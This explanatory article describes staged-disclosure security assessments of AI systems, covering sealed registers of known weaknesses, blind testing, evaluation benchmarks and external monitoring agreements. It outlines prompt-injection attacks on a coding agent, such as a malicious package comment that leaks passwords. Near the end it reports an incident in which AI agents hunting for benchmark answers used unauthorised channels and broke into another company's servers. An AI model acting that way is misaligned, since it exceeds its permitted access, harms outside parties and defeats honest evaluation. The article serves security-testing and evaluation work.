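# Staged disclosure in AI security assessments: blind discovery followed by validation of known weaknesses

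## What is a staged-disclosure security assessment?

A staged-disclosure security assessment is a two-part test of a system whose owner already knows some of its weaknesses. In the first part, outside testers search the system without seeing the owner's list of those weaknesses. In the second part, they receive the list and test the weaknesses on it. Both kinds of testing are old in ordinary computer security, but combining them to assess AI systems is so far mostly a proposal.

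Suppose a company sells an AI coding agent, a language model that reads a customer's code, edits files and runs commands. Its security staff keep a known-issue register, which is a dated list of 20 weaknesses they know about and the status of each. One listed weakness is that a malicious comment in a downloaded software package can make the agent send a customer's passwords to a stranger. Another, which the company has marked as fixed, is that the agent sometimes deletes files without asking for permission.

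The company hires an outside team and gives it two weeks with the agent, keeping the register sealed. At the end of this blind segment, the team reports 12 valid weaknesses. The company then opens the register to the team (the unsealing), and the two sides compare lists under a matching rule they agreed on in advance. Seven of the team's findings each match a different entry. These are rediscoveries, and the rediscovery rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%. The other five match no entry and count as new findings. In the validation segment, the team tests all 20 entries, including the 13 it missed, and may learn that the agent still deletes files despite the fix.

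Those counts are invented, but two weeks is realistic. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists a two-week evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and an eight-day evaluation of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had only four working days with OpenAI's Astra model, although a voluntary standard among evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

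"Disclosure" here means telling the testers about known weaknesses, though security people more often use the word for telling a vendor or the public about a flaw.

### Basic security terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to make a system do what its owner's security rules forbid. Its severity is a grade for how much harm an attacker could cause with it and how easily. The number of entries in a register of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of danger, because one entry may be a leak of every customer's passwords and another a misleading error message.

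*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008; Special Publication 800-115 of NIST, the US standards agency) defines a security assessment as the process of determining how effectively something meets specific security objectives. It distinguishes three methods: testing (working on the system and comparing what it does with what it should do), examination (studying documents, logs and settings), and interviewing staff. In these terms, the blind segment consists mainly of testing, and the unsealing adds one particularly informative document to examine.

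A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with the owner's permission. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares it to a health check that finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. A red team also attacks with permission, but it imitates a particular kind of adversary and targets the whole organisation. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for imitation attacks on banks and other financial firms, a penetration test looks at technical and configuration faults, often in a single system, while a red team test also covers people and processes. AI companies use "red teaming" more loosely, for almost any attempt to make a model misbehave.

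### Access, knowledge and awareness

Security tests differ in how much access the testers have to the system, which of its known weaknesses they are aware of, and whether the defenders know a test is under way. These vary independently, but people who describe security tests often conflate them.

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much access a tester has to a system. A black-box tester has roughly the access an outsider has, such as an account on the public product. A white-box tester has access to the system's internals, such as source code, design documents and, for an AI model, perhaps the numerical weights that training produced. Grey-box covers everything in between.

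None of this determines whether the tester has seen the register. A white-box tester can read all of the coding agent's source code without learning which of its faults the company has already noticed, although comments in real code may reveal some of them and make the list harder to seal. A tester with only a public account can also hold the full register and try each entry through that account. Ordinary practice already separates information about the system from the list of its known flaws to some degree. Under the penetration-testing guidance on communitiesuk, a British government department's developer site, teams are expected to share documentation such as up-to-date architecture diagrams with the testers beforehand. An architecture diagram shows how the parts of a system connect and need not reveal any known flaws.

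Defender awareness concerns the staff who would notice an attack and respond to it, not the assessors. Scarfone and colleagues call a test overt if the organisation's IT staff know about it and covert if only upper management does. Their section on overt and covert testing is inconsistent, though, because it introduces the distinction as a matter of the assessors' previous knowledge of the target and then defines both kinds by what the IT staff know. They also call overt testing "white hat testing", which a newcomer can easily mistake for white-box testing.

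A staged-disclosure assessment specifies only what the testers know about the register. The company can give them any level of access and can choose whether to tell its defenders about the assessment.

### What is different about AI systems

The target of a security assessment is usually less clear for an AI system than for a banking website, because there are at least four candidates: the model, the safeguards around it (filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch for misbehaviour), the agent product that gives the model tools and permissions, and the company's infrastructure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. That approach leaves out most of what can go wrong with an agent that runs commands.

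Testers also often work on a version that no customer uses. OpenAI (2026) says that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards to measure a model's underlying capability. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received both the final version and a "railfree" one. Each entry in the register therefore has to state which configuration it concerns. Otherwise testers may get credit for finding a weakness that the shipped product blocks, or lose credit for missing one in a filter that their version did not include.

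Failures are also probabilistic. An ordinary software bug tends to appear every time someone repeats the same steps, but a language model can resist an attack nine times and fail on the tenth. Suppose a hidden instruction hijacks the coding agent in 5% of attempts. A team that tries it ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing it work at least once, so even a team with exactly the right idea is more likely than not to miss the weakness. For the same reason, ten clean runs after the unsealing are weak evidence that a fix works.

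Entries in AI registers also tend to stay open longer than entries for ordinary software vulnerabilities, which usually close once the vendor issues a patch. In a prompt injection attack, for example, text that an agent reads while working (on a web page, in an email, in a code comment) contains instructions, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Developers can make such attacks succeed less often, but susceptibility to them can persist through several versions of a model. Developers do not expect their registers to empty, either. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the company expects new vulnerabilities and limitations of its safeguards to emerge. Because entries stay open so long, some describe weaknesses that every competent tester has read about, and a team that has not seen the register can still arrive knowing to try prompt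 injection first.

### Where the parts come from

The idea of starting with less information appears in the 2008 NIST guide. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish external testing, which is done from outside the organisation's security perimeter, from internal testing, which starts inside the network. They say that when an organisation wants both, the external test usually comes first, especially if the same people will do both. Otherwise the testers would learn insider information that an adversary would lack, making the external test less valid. Sealing the register extends that reasoning from network layouts to known weaknesses.

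Their account of covert testing gives reasons not to make a blind segment covert by habit. A covert test examines the damage an adversary could do and does not try to identify every vulnerability. Testers normally get in through the most basic ones, and they have to work slowly to avoid notice, which makes the test longer and more expensive. Covert testing gives a better picture of everyday security, because system administrators are not on heightened alert. But an assessor who mainly wants to know how much of a register of known weaknesses outsiders can find has good reason to tell the defenders about the test and spend the two weeks searching.

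TIBER-EU has the more elaborate sequence. Under the ECB's current text, from January 2025, only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and the defenders (the "blue team") do not. The attackers spend two or three weeks writing a plan, then attack live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or information about a target, which is logged. When the attack phase ends, the head of the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The attackers report within four weeks. The defenders then write their own report, matching what they noticed and did to each of the attackers' steps. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides go through it step by step in a replay exercise, then hold a "purple teaming" exercise on alternative scenarios and issues the attack could not cover. The 2025 revision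 made purple teaming mandatory, according to the ECB's summary of the changes.

This resembles staged disclosure, but in TIBER-EU the defenders start out uninformed and later learn what the attackers did. Nobody withholds a list of known weaknesses from the attackers. The final summary report must cover 15 items, including any leg-ups, but none of them is a comparison with what the firm knew before the test. The ECB also favours sharing information, saying that in its experience firms gain more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information. The order of work carries over to AI, with a secret contest followed by joint examination, and so does the habit of recording every piece of help so that a reader can tell what the testers managed alone.

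### How far AI assessors use the design

As of late November 2026, no AI developer or assessor appears to have published an assessment that reports both a blind segment and a later stage in which the assessors see the register of known weaknesses. Published work covers only parts of this process, though some developers or assessors may have run a full one privately.

The discovery stage is common. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the teams apply their own methods. In September 2025 CyberScoop reported that US and British government researchers had found "previously undiscovered vulnerabilities" in OpenAI and Anthropic systems. Somebody must have checked these vulnerabilities against what the companies already knew in order to call them undiscovered, so the data for a rediscovery rate probably existed, but the public account is about the new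 findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes ongoing testing with access at various stages of model development, rather than a single blind round. A team that returns for each version remembers the weaknesses it saw earlier, so its testing gradually becomes less blind even if nobody shows it a list of known weaknesses.

Other assessments give assessors information from the start. For its June evaluation, METR received the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide for assessors and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The closest public example of a deep-access security review is the one METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out at OpenAI in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports new vulnerabilities but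 does not mention a register.

This is partly because the companies set most of the terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and place the best current practice at the lowest level. They want auditors to use deep access to verify the companies' safety and security claims. A register is such a claim, because in it the company states which weaknesses it knows about and which it has fixed.

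Outside evaluators gained some deeper access in autumn 2026. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. At the end of that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, including source code, model checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), training data and monitoring systems.

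The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of the detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
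- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are mostly studies of how models behave, so they overlap only partly with a security assessment in the NIST sense. They are also narrower than what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold information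 merely because it is unfavourable. The published terms do not describe a sealed list or a staged opening.

Even so, this is the setting in which staged disclosure becomes a practical question. A team with only a public account can't see the register, so nobody has to decide when to disclose it. A team with access to internal systems may see much of what the company knows on its first day, unless someone has arranged otherwise. Apollo's access in its first stage includes behaviours that OpenAI's monitors have already flagged. METR's includes the monitoring records for the training run, which it can hardly do without, because it has to know what the monitors caught to identify what they missed. Those records are a partial register, and whoever plans such an assessment has to decide whether to share them at the start or let the team search for a while first.

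## Why not give the testers the list of known weaknesses at the start?

Giving the testers the register on the first day is the simplest option, and it is sensible for many assessments. The company with the coding agent could give its outside team all 20 entries to check, and the team could spend the remaining time looking for new weaknesses. However, the company would never learn how many of the 20 the team could have found without the register.

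The organization commissioning the assessment could instead withhold the list of known weaknesses throughout, share it partway through, or hire two teams and give the list to only one.

| Design | What the company can learn | What it can't learn | Tester time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register given at the start | Whether each entry still works; new weaknesses, including variants of entries | How many entries outsiders would find unaided | One team, with no time spent on rediscovery |
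| Register never given | The rediscovery rate; new findings from an unsteered search | The current state of the entries that the team missed | One team, with part of its time spent on rediscovery |
| Staged disclosure | The rediscovery rate; new findings from an unsteered search; then the state of every entry | What the same team would have found with the register from the start | One team for longer, because validation follows the search |
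| Parallel teams, one with the register | Everything that staged disclosure shows, plus a rough comparison of informed and uninformed searching | Whether a difference comes from the register or from the teams' skill | Two teams |

If the company never discloses its register of known weaknesses, it can still compare the team's report with the register, but no outsider can check the comparison.

Checking known weaknesses takes a lot of time in any design that includes it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of AI agents' hacking skills, cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. At that rate, a register of 20 weaknesses would take 100 hours to check. A team of three has 240 working hours in two weeks, so it would have only 140 left for new searching, even if it got the register on the first day.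 The estimate is for ordinary software. An AI weakness that appears in 5% of attempts takes many repetitions to reproduce, although a script can do most of them.

Parallel teams make a weak comparison when there is only one team on each side, even though the design looks like the most informative in the table. If the informed team reports nine new findings and the uninformed team five, the register may have helped, or the informed team may have had better testers. Finding out which would require several teams on each side, and few companies will pay for that.

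### The arguments for blindness and for telling

A blind finding confirms independently that a weakness is real and shows that people without inside information can find it. Suppose the outside team discovers on its own, within two weeks, that a comment in a software package can make the agent send out passwords. Attackers could probably find this too, which is a reason for the company to fix it sooner. If the team had reproduced the attack from the register's description, the company would have learned only that the attack works.

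Seeing the register at the start may also steer testers toward areas the company has already searched, which depend on whom it employs and what it worries about. If 15 of the 20 entries are prompt injections because the company has two prompt-injection specialists and nobody who understands its payment system, a team that starts from the register may also spend its two weeks on prompt injection. Testers who haven't seen the register have habits too, but are less likely to share the company's.

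However, the company already knew about seven of the 12 weaknesses that the team reported in the example. It paid for the hours spent finding, proving and writing up those seven, and a sceptical manager could fairly call that waste. If the team had had the register, it could have started from the password leak and tested whether the same trick works through an email or a web page. Known weaknesses can also combine. A way to write text into a log file looks minor, and so does the agent's tendency to follow instructions in log files, but together they let a stranger control the agent. A team that has both entries can notice this on the first day. In the ECB's experience, firms also gain more from a test when they share more information, and there are safety reasons to warn testers about some weaknesses at the start.

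Staged disclosure keeps most of these benefits but delays them, because the team still receives the register and can look for variants during the validation segment. The disagreement is therefore about how much having the list changes a search. If the list hardly steers testers, a blind segment protects only the measurement of what they can find alone. But each blind day loses a lot of productive testing if the list would have helped them enormously.

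### Do existing findings steer a human reviewer?

The closest experiments come from code review, in which programmers read a colleague's change before it goes into a product. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether seeing an existing comment about a bug biases the search for others. 85 developers each reviewed one of two short Java changes, which contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected these developers to find the other similar bug more often and the different bug less often.

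In one change, the comment pointed out a missing check for an empty ("null") value passed into a method, which reviewers tend not to look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found the other bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who did not see it. Spadini and colleagues describe developers who saw the comment as 12 times more likely to find the bug, but 12 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about five. In the other change, the comment pointed out a logic error of a kind that reviewers look for anyway. The second such bug was found by 10 of the 22 developers who saw the comment and 8 of the 25 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

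The results for the bug unrelated to the comment matter more for the steering argument. In the change with the null-value comment, 67% of the developers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 82% of those who did not see it. In the other change, the figures were 59% and 64%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of neglected bugs without distracting them from others.

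That seems too confident. Both differences go in the direction the researchers had feared, but the first comparison had only 38 people, and its 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.09 to 2.00. This is compatible with a severe loss, no effect or even a gain. The experiment also differs greatly from a security assessment. A list of 20 entries could steer people more than a single comment does, but two weeks of work leave more time to look elsewhere than a short review.

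In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) studied a different kind of help. They gave 150 developers a 160-line Java change with two planted vulnerabilities. One wrote a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers varied the instructions at random.

| What the reviewers received | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
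|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| An instruction to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The instruction and a seven-item checklist tailored to the change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) The simple instruction made a very large difference. Neither checklist added a statistically significant benefit, even though both included items that covered the two vulnerabilities. Reviewers who had a checklist and still missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

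Hired security testers already know to look for security problems, so a register can't help them the way the instruction helped participants in the experiment. The checklist result suggests that general reminders add little for people who are already looking. A register entry is much more specific than a checklist question, though, because it describes an actual fault and often gives its location. The experiment also can't show whether a list draws attention away from unlisted faults, because both planted vulnerabilities were on the checklists.

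The two experiments leave the worry about steering plausible but unproven. They do show that a specific pointer can greatly help people find a kind of fault they normally ignore. The stronger reason for a blind segment is therefore that a team that has had such pointers can no longer show what it would have found without them.

### AI agents with and without a description

The effect of information is easier to study in AI agents, because researchers can run the same agent on the same vulnerability with and without a description of it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is an early and widely cited example. It tested an agent built on GPT-4 against 15 real vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the description from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 7% (one of the 15)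 when it did not.

Without the descriptions, the agent correctly identified five of the 15 vulnerabilities but exploited only one of those five, so the descriptions must have helped it build attacks as well as find vulnerabilities. GPT-4 is several generations old, and its percentages are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, found a smaller gap. They tested three agent systems, all running GPT-4o, on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. With five attempts per vulnerability, the agents exploited up to 13% without a description and up to 25% with one. (The paper's introduction gives 13% for the informed setting, but its results section and conclusion give 25%.)

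One of the three systems, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it had sometimes broken in through an easier vulnerability than the one described. In a payroll program, for example, the described vulnerability was in the page for payroll items, but AutoGPT got in through the login form. The benchmark counts this as a success because it accepts any of eight kinds of damage, however the agent causes it. A staged-disclosure assessment would record the login vulnerability as a new finding and the payroll-items vulnerability as missed. A description can evidently narrow a search, at least for AI agents of that generation.

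The same experiment shows that telling testers more doesn't reliably save time. AutoGPT averaged about an hour per task without a description and under five minutes with one, but T-Agent took slightly longer with the description. Costs were the same or slightly higher with descriptions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that informed agents may explore further and run for more steps.

CyberGym offers the finest scale of information. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, all of them faults in how a program handles memory, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers the fault. Wang and colleagues define four levels of help:

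- At Level 0 the agent gets only the vulnerable code.
- Level 1 adds a written description of the vulnerability.
- Level 2 adds a record of where in the code the program crashes.
- Level 3 adds the patch that fixed the fault and the corrected code.

The levels resemble a company's choices about its register, where an entry may contain just a sentence or the full details of a fix. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses Level 1 as the most realistic setting because Levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution.

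When the benchmark came out, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks at Level 1. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Tech Jack Solutions points out that the Mythos score isn't strictly comparable with the original results, because it covers all 1,507 tasks and they cover a subset of 300. Still, the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. As depthfirst notes, companies still mostly publish Level 1 results. These show that current agents are very good at reproducing a memory fault that someone has described to them, but without matching Level 0 results, nobody can tell how much the description contributed.

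In CyberGym, agents trying to reproduce particular vulnerabilities from descriptions accidentally triggered ten previously unknown ones and exposed 17 inadequate patches. Having a description did not stop them from running into other faults, but these accidents are weak evidence of how widely the agents would have searched without one.

*BountyBench* (2025) provides better evidence on finding vulnerabilities unaided. It uses vulnerabilities for which companies paid outside researchers a reward, known as a bug bounty. *ExploitBench* (2026) describes the three tasks in *BountyBench* as Detect, Exploit and Patch, across 40 bounties in 25 systems. The *BountyBench* prompt for the Exploit task gives the agent the original bounty report.

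*Antiproof* (2026) presents a system for finding vulnerabilities and tests it on the *BountyBench* projects without giving it a report. A finding counted only if it was equivalent in meaning to the known vulnerability, so the scoring resembled a matching rule and the result is close to a rediscovery rate. The system found 44 of 46 vulnerabilities (96%), while the best earlier detection rate its developers knew of was 20%. Readers have reason to discount this result because the developers tested their own system, the vulnerabilities were public and could have been in the underlying model's training data, and a detection rate leaves out false reports. Even so, it would be unwise to assume in late 2026 that AI agents can exploit vulnerabilities described to them but can't find many on their own.

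*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It used 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects to compare agents that had to do everything themselves with agents that were given an input that triggers the fault and the resulting crash log. Agents were good at writing patches but had difficulty finding the faults and producing inputs that trigger them. The two results can both be right, since *CyberGym-E2E* requires an input that triggers a memory fault, in projects with a median of 613,227 lines of code, while the 96% result required only a matching report.

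Publicly known vulnerabilities are a problem for all these comparisons, because an agent that isn't given the description may remember it from training. Heldt, Turk and colleagues reduced this problem in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) by using five software environments with nonpublic vulnerabilities. Some agents received only basic instructions, while others also received hints about where in the source code to look. The hints raised the average repair score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.11 in two environments and 0.19 in a third, and made no difference in the other two.

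A separate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol also had mixed results. Heldt and colleagues could compare nine pairs of repair runs, each with one run given a hint and one without. The hint improved the result in one pair, and the other eight tied. In the pair that improved, both agents blocked the original attack, but only the agent with the hint produced a patch that also handled additional security cases. This slightly supports the claim that informed testers do deeper work. Among seven pairs of attack runs, one improved with the hint, two got worse and four tied, although some of these pairs also differed in configuration.

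These results range from no effect to a twelvefold difference, so it is hard to say in general how much a blind segment hinders testers. Knowing only a weakness's location may not help, while a full description once turned a nearly useless agent into a fairly capable one. A blind segment also costs little when the testers are AI agents. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, an agent's work on one task cost between $0.60 and $1.70 on average, so a company concerned about wasting money on rediscovery should focus mainly on the cost of having people read and verify the agents' reports.

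### People can't unlearn the register

The main argument for staged disclosure is that testers can't forget the register once they have read it. If the team searches blind first and then reads the register, the company gets a measurement of unaided searching followed by informed testing of every entry. If the team starts with the register, the company can no longer measure what that team would find unaided. This argument holds even if the company doubts that reading the register changes where testers look.

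Asking informed testers afterwards what they would have found without the list is a poor substitute for blind testing, because people are evidently unreliable judges of how much a hint helped them. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, half of the developers who saw the comment about a logic mistake and found the similar bug said the comment had influenced them extremely. Yet developers who saw the comment did not find that bug significantly more often than those who didn't.

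Braz and colleagues describe an earlier code-review experiment that followed the same order as a staged-disclosure assessment. Developers first reviewed the code without a warning, and many missed a well-known vulnerability. The researchers then told them the code contained one, and a significant portion of those who had missed it found it. Because the blind review came first, the researchers could see what the same developers found before and after the warning.

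Staged disclosure measures unaided searching well, but it is a poor measure of how much the register helps, because the testers have already had practice by the time they see it. After two weeks with the coding agent, the outside team would probably find a few more weaknesses in a third week even if the register stayed closed.

If the company hires the same testers again next year, only entries added since this year's unsealing can count in the new blind segment. Hiring new testers avoids this limit, but they have to learn the system from the beginning.

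### Random assignment with AI testers

An AI agent can start each run in the same state if nobody carries over its memory or files, so a copy that has read the register doesn't affect one that hasn't. The company could start 40 copies of one testing agent on the same day and give the register to 20 chosen at random. The other 20 would supply the blind results, and neither group would have had more practice.

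This avoids the weakness of parallel human teams, because the copies have the same skill and differ only by chance and by what they have read. If the informed copies report more new findings than the uninformed ones, and the gap is too large for chance, the register caused the difference. Repetition also gives the company a rough estimate of how likely this agent is to find each known weakness in one run, rather than only whether it found it once. For example, six of the 20 uninformed copies might find the password leak while none finds the file deletion.

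The company could go further and give every copy a different random half of the register, so that each entry is open to about half the copies and sealed for the rest. It could then test the steering argument directly by checking whether a copy with many prompt-injection entries neglects the payment system. The sealing would be imperfect, since an entry about malicious code comments might lead an agent to the weakness in a sealed entry about malicious emails.

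Random assignment matters even with identical copies, because they may run under different conditions. Heldt and colleagues ran the same agent with and without hints but do not mention assigning runs at random, and they found different provider or configuration settings in five of the attack pairs they inspected. If all the informed copies run on Monday and all the uninformed ones on Friday, a change in the model provider's service between those days could be mistaken for an effect of the register.

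More copies don't make the agent more like an outside attacker, though. If the model never tests the payment system, 1,000 copies may all miss the same fault. Results also vary widely between agents. In Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic environments, average attack scores ranged from 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.60 for Opus 5, each running in its own tool setup. An assessment that used only one of these agents would measure that agent precisely but mislead readers about what outsiders can find.

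A fresh copy may still know a published weakness from its training, or look it up if it has internet access. It may even try to get the answers by unauthorised means. Heldt and colleagues recall a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, looking for solutions to a benchmark, coordinated through unauthorised channels and broke into servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. If an uninformed copy can reach the register, or exchange messages with a copy that has read it, its results are no longer blind.

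The order still matters because people usually direct the agents and judge their reports. A tester who has read the informed copies' findings can't then give the uninformed copies neutral instructions. The company can have different staff handle the two groups, or withhold the informed copies' reports until the uninformed runs have ended.

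## How is the list sealed and the blind segment run?

The findings can be meaningfully compared with the register only if the company writes the register before the search starts, keeps it from the testers, and can later prove that it wasn't changed. A control team does most of this work. Its members are the few people who know both the register and the test plan, and they have the authority to stop the test.

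### Building the register

The company with the coding agent probably has its known weaknesses spread across open tickets in the engineering tracker, incident reports, earlier test results, emails from outside researchers, and perhaps a page of prompts that worked for its own red team. The control team has to gather them all. Under *HackerOne Process*, a page in the software company GitLab's handbook, staff check each outside researcher's report against both the bug bounty platform HackerOne and their own tracker before calling it a duplicate. A company that checks only one place will later count some of its old weaknesses as new findings.

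The control team then merges duplicates, because the same weakness may appear in several places under different names. It should use the matching rule that it will later apply to the testers' findings, so that the register and the testers' report count weaknesses in the same way. *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older page from the CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists common causes of miscounting: too little research into how pieces of code are related, two organisations numbering the same fault without talking to each other, and typing errors. A company with several departments can make the same mistakes.

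The entry for the password leak might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Component and version | Package-reading tool, agent version 3.2, with the standard filters on |
| Root cause | The agent can send data to an outside address without the customer's approval |
| Conditions | The customer installs a package that contains a malicious comment |
| Impact | A stranger receives the customer's passwords |
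| Severity | High |
| Evidence | A saved transcript and a test script; the attack worked in 11 of 200 attempts |
| Discovery date | 3 March, by the company's own red team |
| Status | Open, not public |

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the current rules for numbering public vulnerabilities, recommend that a record contain enough information to identify a vulnerability uniquely and distinguish it from similar ones. This is a good standard for a register too, because nobody can fairly match a finding to an entry if a stranger couldn't tell which fault the entry describes.

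After gathering and merging, the company has 28 open entries, more than the 20 weaknesses its security staff had listed. The control team decides that withholding four of them would be too risky and makes them early-disclosure entries, which the testers learn about before testing starts. The company seals the other 24.

Weaknesses that the company believes it has fixed, such as the file deletion, go on a separate list. The team will test them after the unsealing, but they don't count toward the rediscovery rate, because nobody can find a weakness that is really gone. If the team finds one during the blind segment, the company reports it as a failed fix.

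### Freezing and sealing

On a fixed day, the control team freezes the register and computes its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. The company gives the hash to the testers and a third party. When the company opens the register two weeks later, they compute the hash again and check whether it matches the original.

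The company can also hash each entry separately, which lets it reveal one entry early without exposing the others. But entries are short and partly predictable, so a tester could guess the wording of one, hash the guess and see whether it matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it.

Anthropic does something similar in public with the ledger on its disclosure dashboard, which lists one hash for each vulnerability it reports to software maintainers. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer about a vulnerability, the entry contains only the hash and a "date committed". That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. For a sealed register, the date that matters is therefore when somebody outside the company received the hash, because the discovery dates inside the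 file are only the company's own claims.

A hash also cannot show that the company left its worst weakness off the list. It is useless if the company loses the file, or if the company lodges different registers with different people and later reveals whichever suits it. Lodging a full copy with a law firm or an auditor solves the last two problems, and the third party can then check the entries for vagueness before the search begins. However, one more organisation then holds a list of working attacks on the product.

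The company's staff will keep finding weaknesses during the two weeks. They can record these in a dated supplement, which the testers receive when the list is unsealed, but the rediscovery rate excludes them.

### Scope and effort

Before the search, the company and the testers agree in writing which version of the agent to test, with which filters, for how many hours and with what tools. They also agree on what makes a finding valid. Since the agent fails only some of the time, they might require that an attack work at least three times in 100 attempts.

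With AI testers, effort includes the model and the budget, and both can change the result a great deal. In the end-to-end benchmark by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the detection stage in 39.7% of tasks under a spending cap and in 66.3% without one. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a blind run in which every agent received the same 265 code changes, each of which introduced a flaw, and none received the reference answer or the later fix. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of the flaws and Claude Sonnet 5 found 59%, in the same general-purpose coding tool. A company that chose its AI tester after seeing some results could therefore pick one that produced the rediscovery rate it wanted.

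A scope statement can reveal what is on the register. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, Travis Anderson of the bug bounty platform Intigriti writes that an owner with the same fault in many places may temporarily put that class of vulnerability out of scope while working on a fix. That is reasonable in a bounty programme, which aims to avoid paying for 50 reports of one problem. But if testers in a blind segment are told not to report malicious comments in packages, they learn that malicious comments work. The plan should therefore define the scope by component ("the package reader, the file tools and the payment system"), not by weakness.

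### What counts as the same weakness

Suppose the coding agent must ask the customer before it uploads a file, but the upload tool never checks whether the customer agreed. The company found this weakness by prompting the agent to back up a project to an outside address. A tester finds it by hiding a different prompt in a bug report, instructing the agent to attach a file to its reply.

These are one weakness if they are grouped by root cause, because adding the missing permission check stops both. The tester has then made a rediscovery. They are two if grouped by attack path, because the backup prompt has to come from someone who can give the agent orders, while anybody can send in a bug report. In that case, the tester has made a new finding and missed the register entry.

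Ordinary computer security largely counts faults by root cause, which people judge by how many fixes the faults need. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed assigning catalogue numbers according to the number of separate fixes instead of the type of vulnerability. The programme's current rules recommend different numbers for vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently, and a single number if it isn't clear whether they can. Anderson's test is whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the other one.

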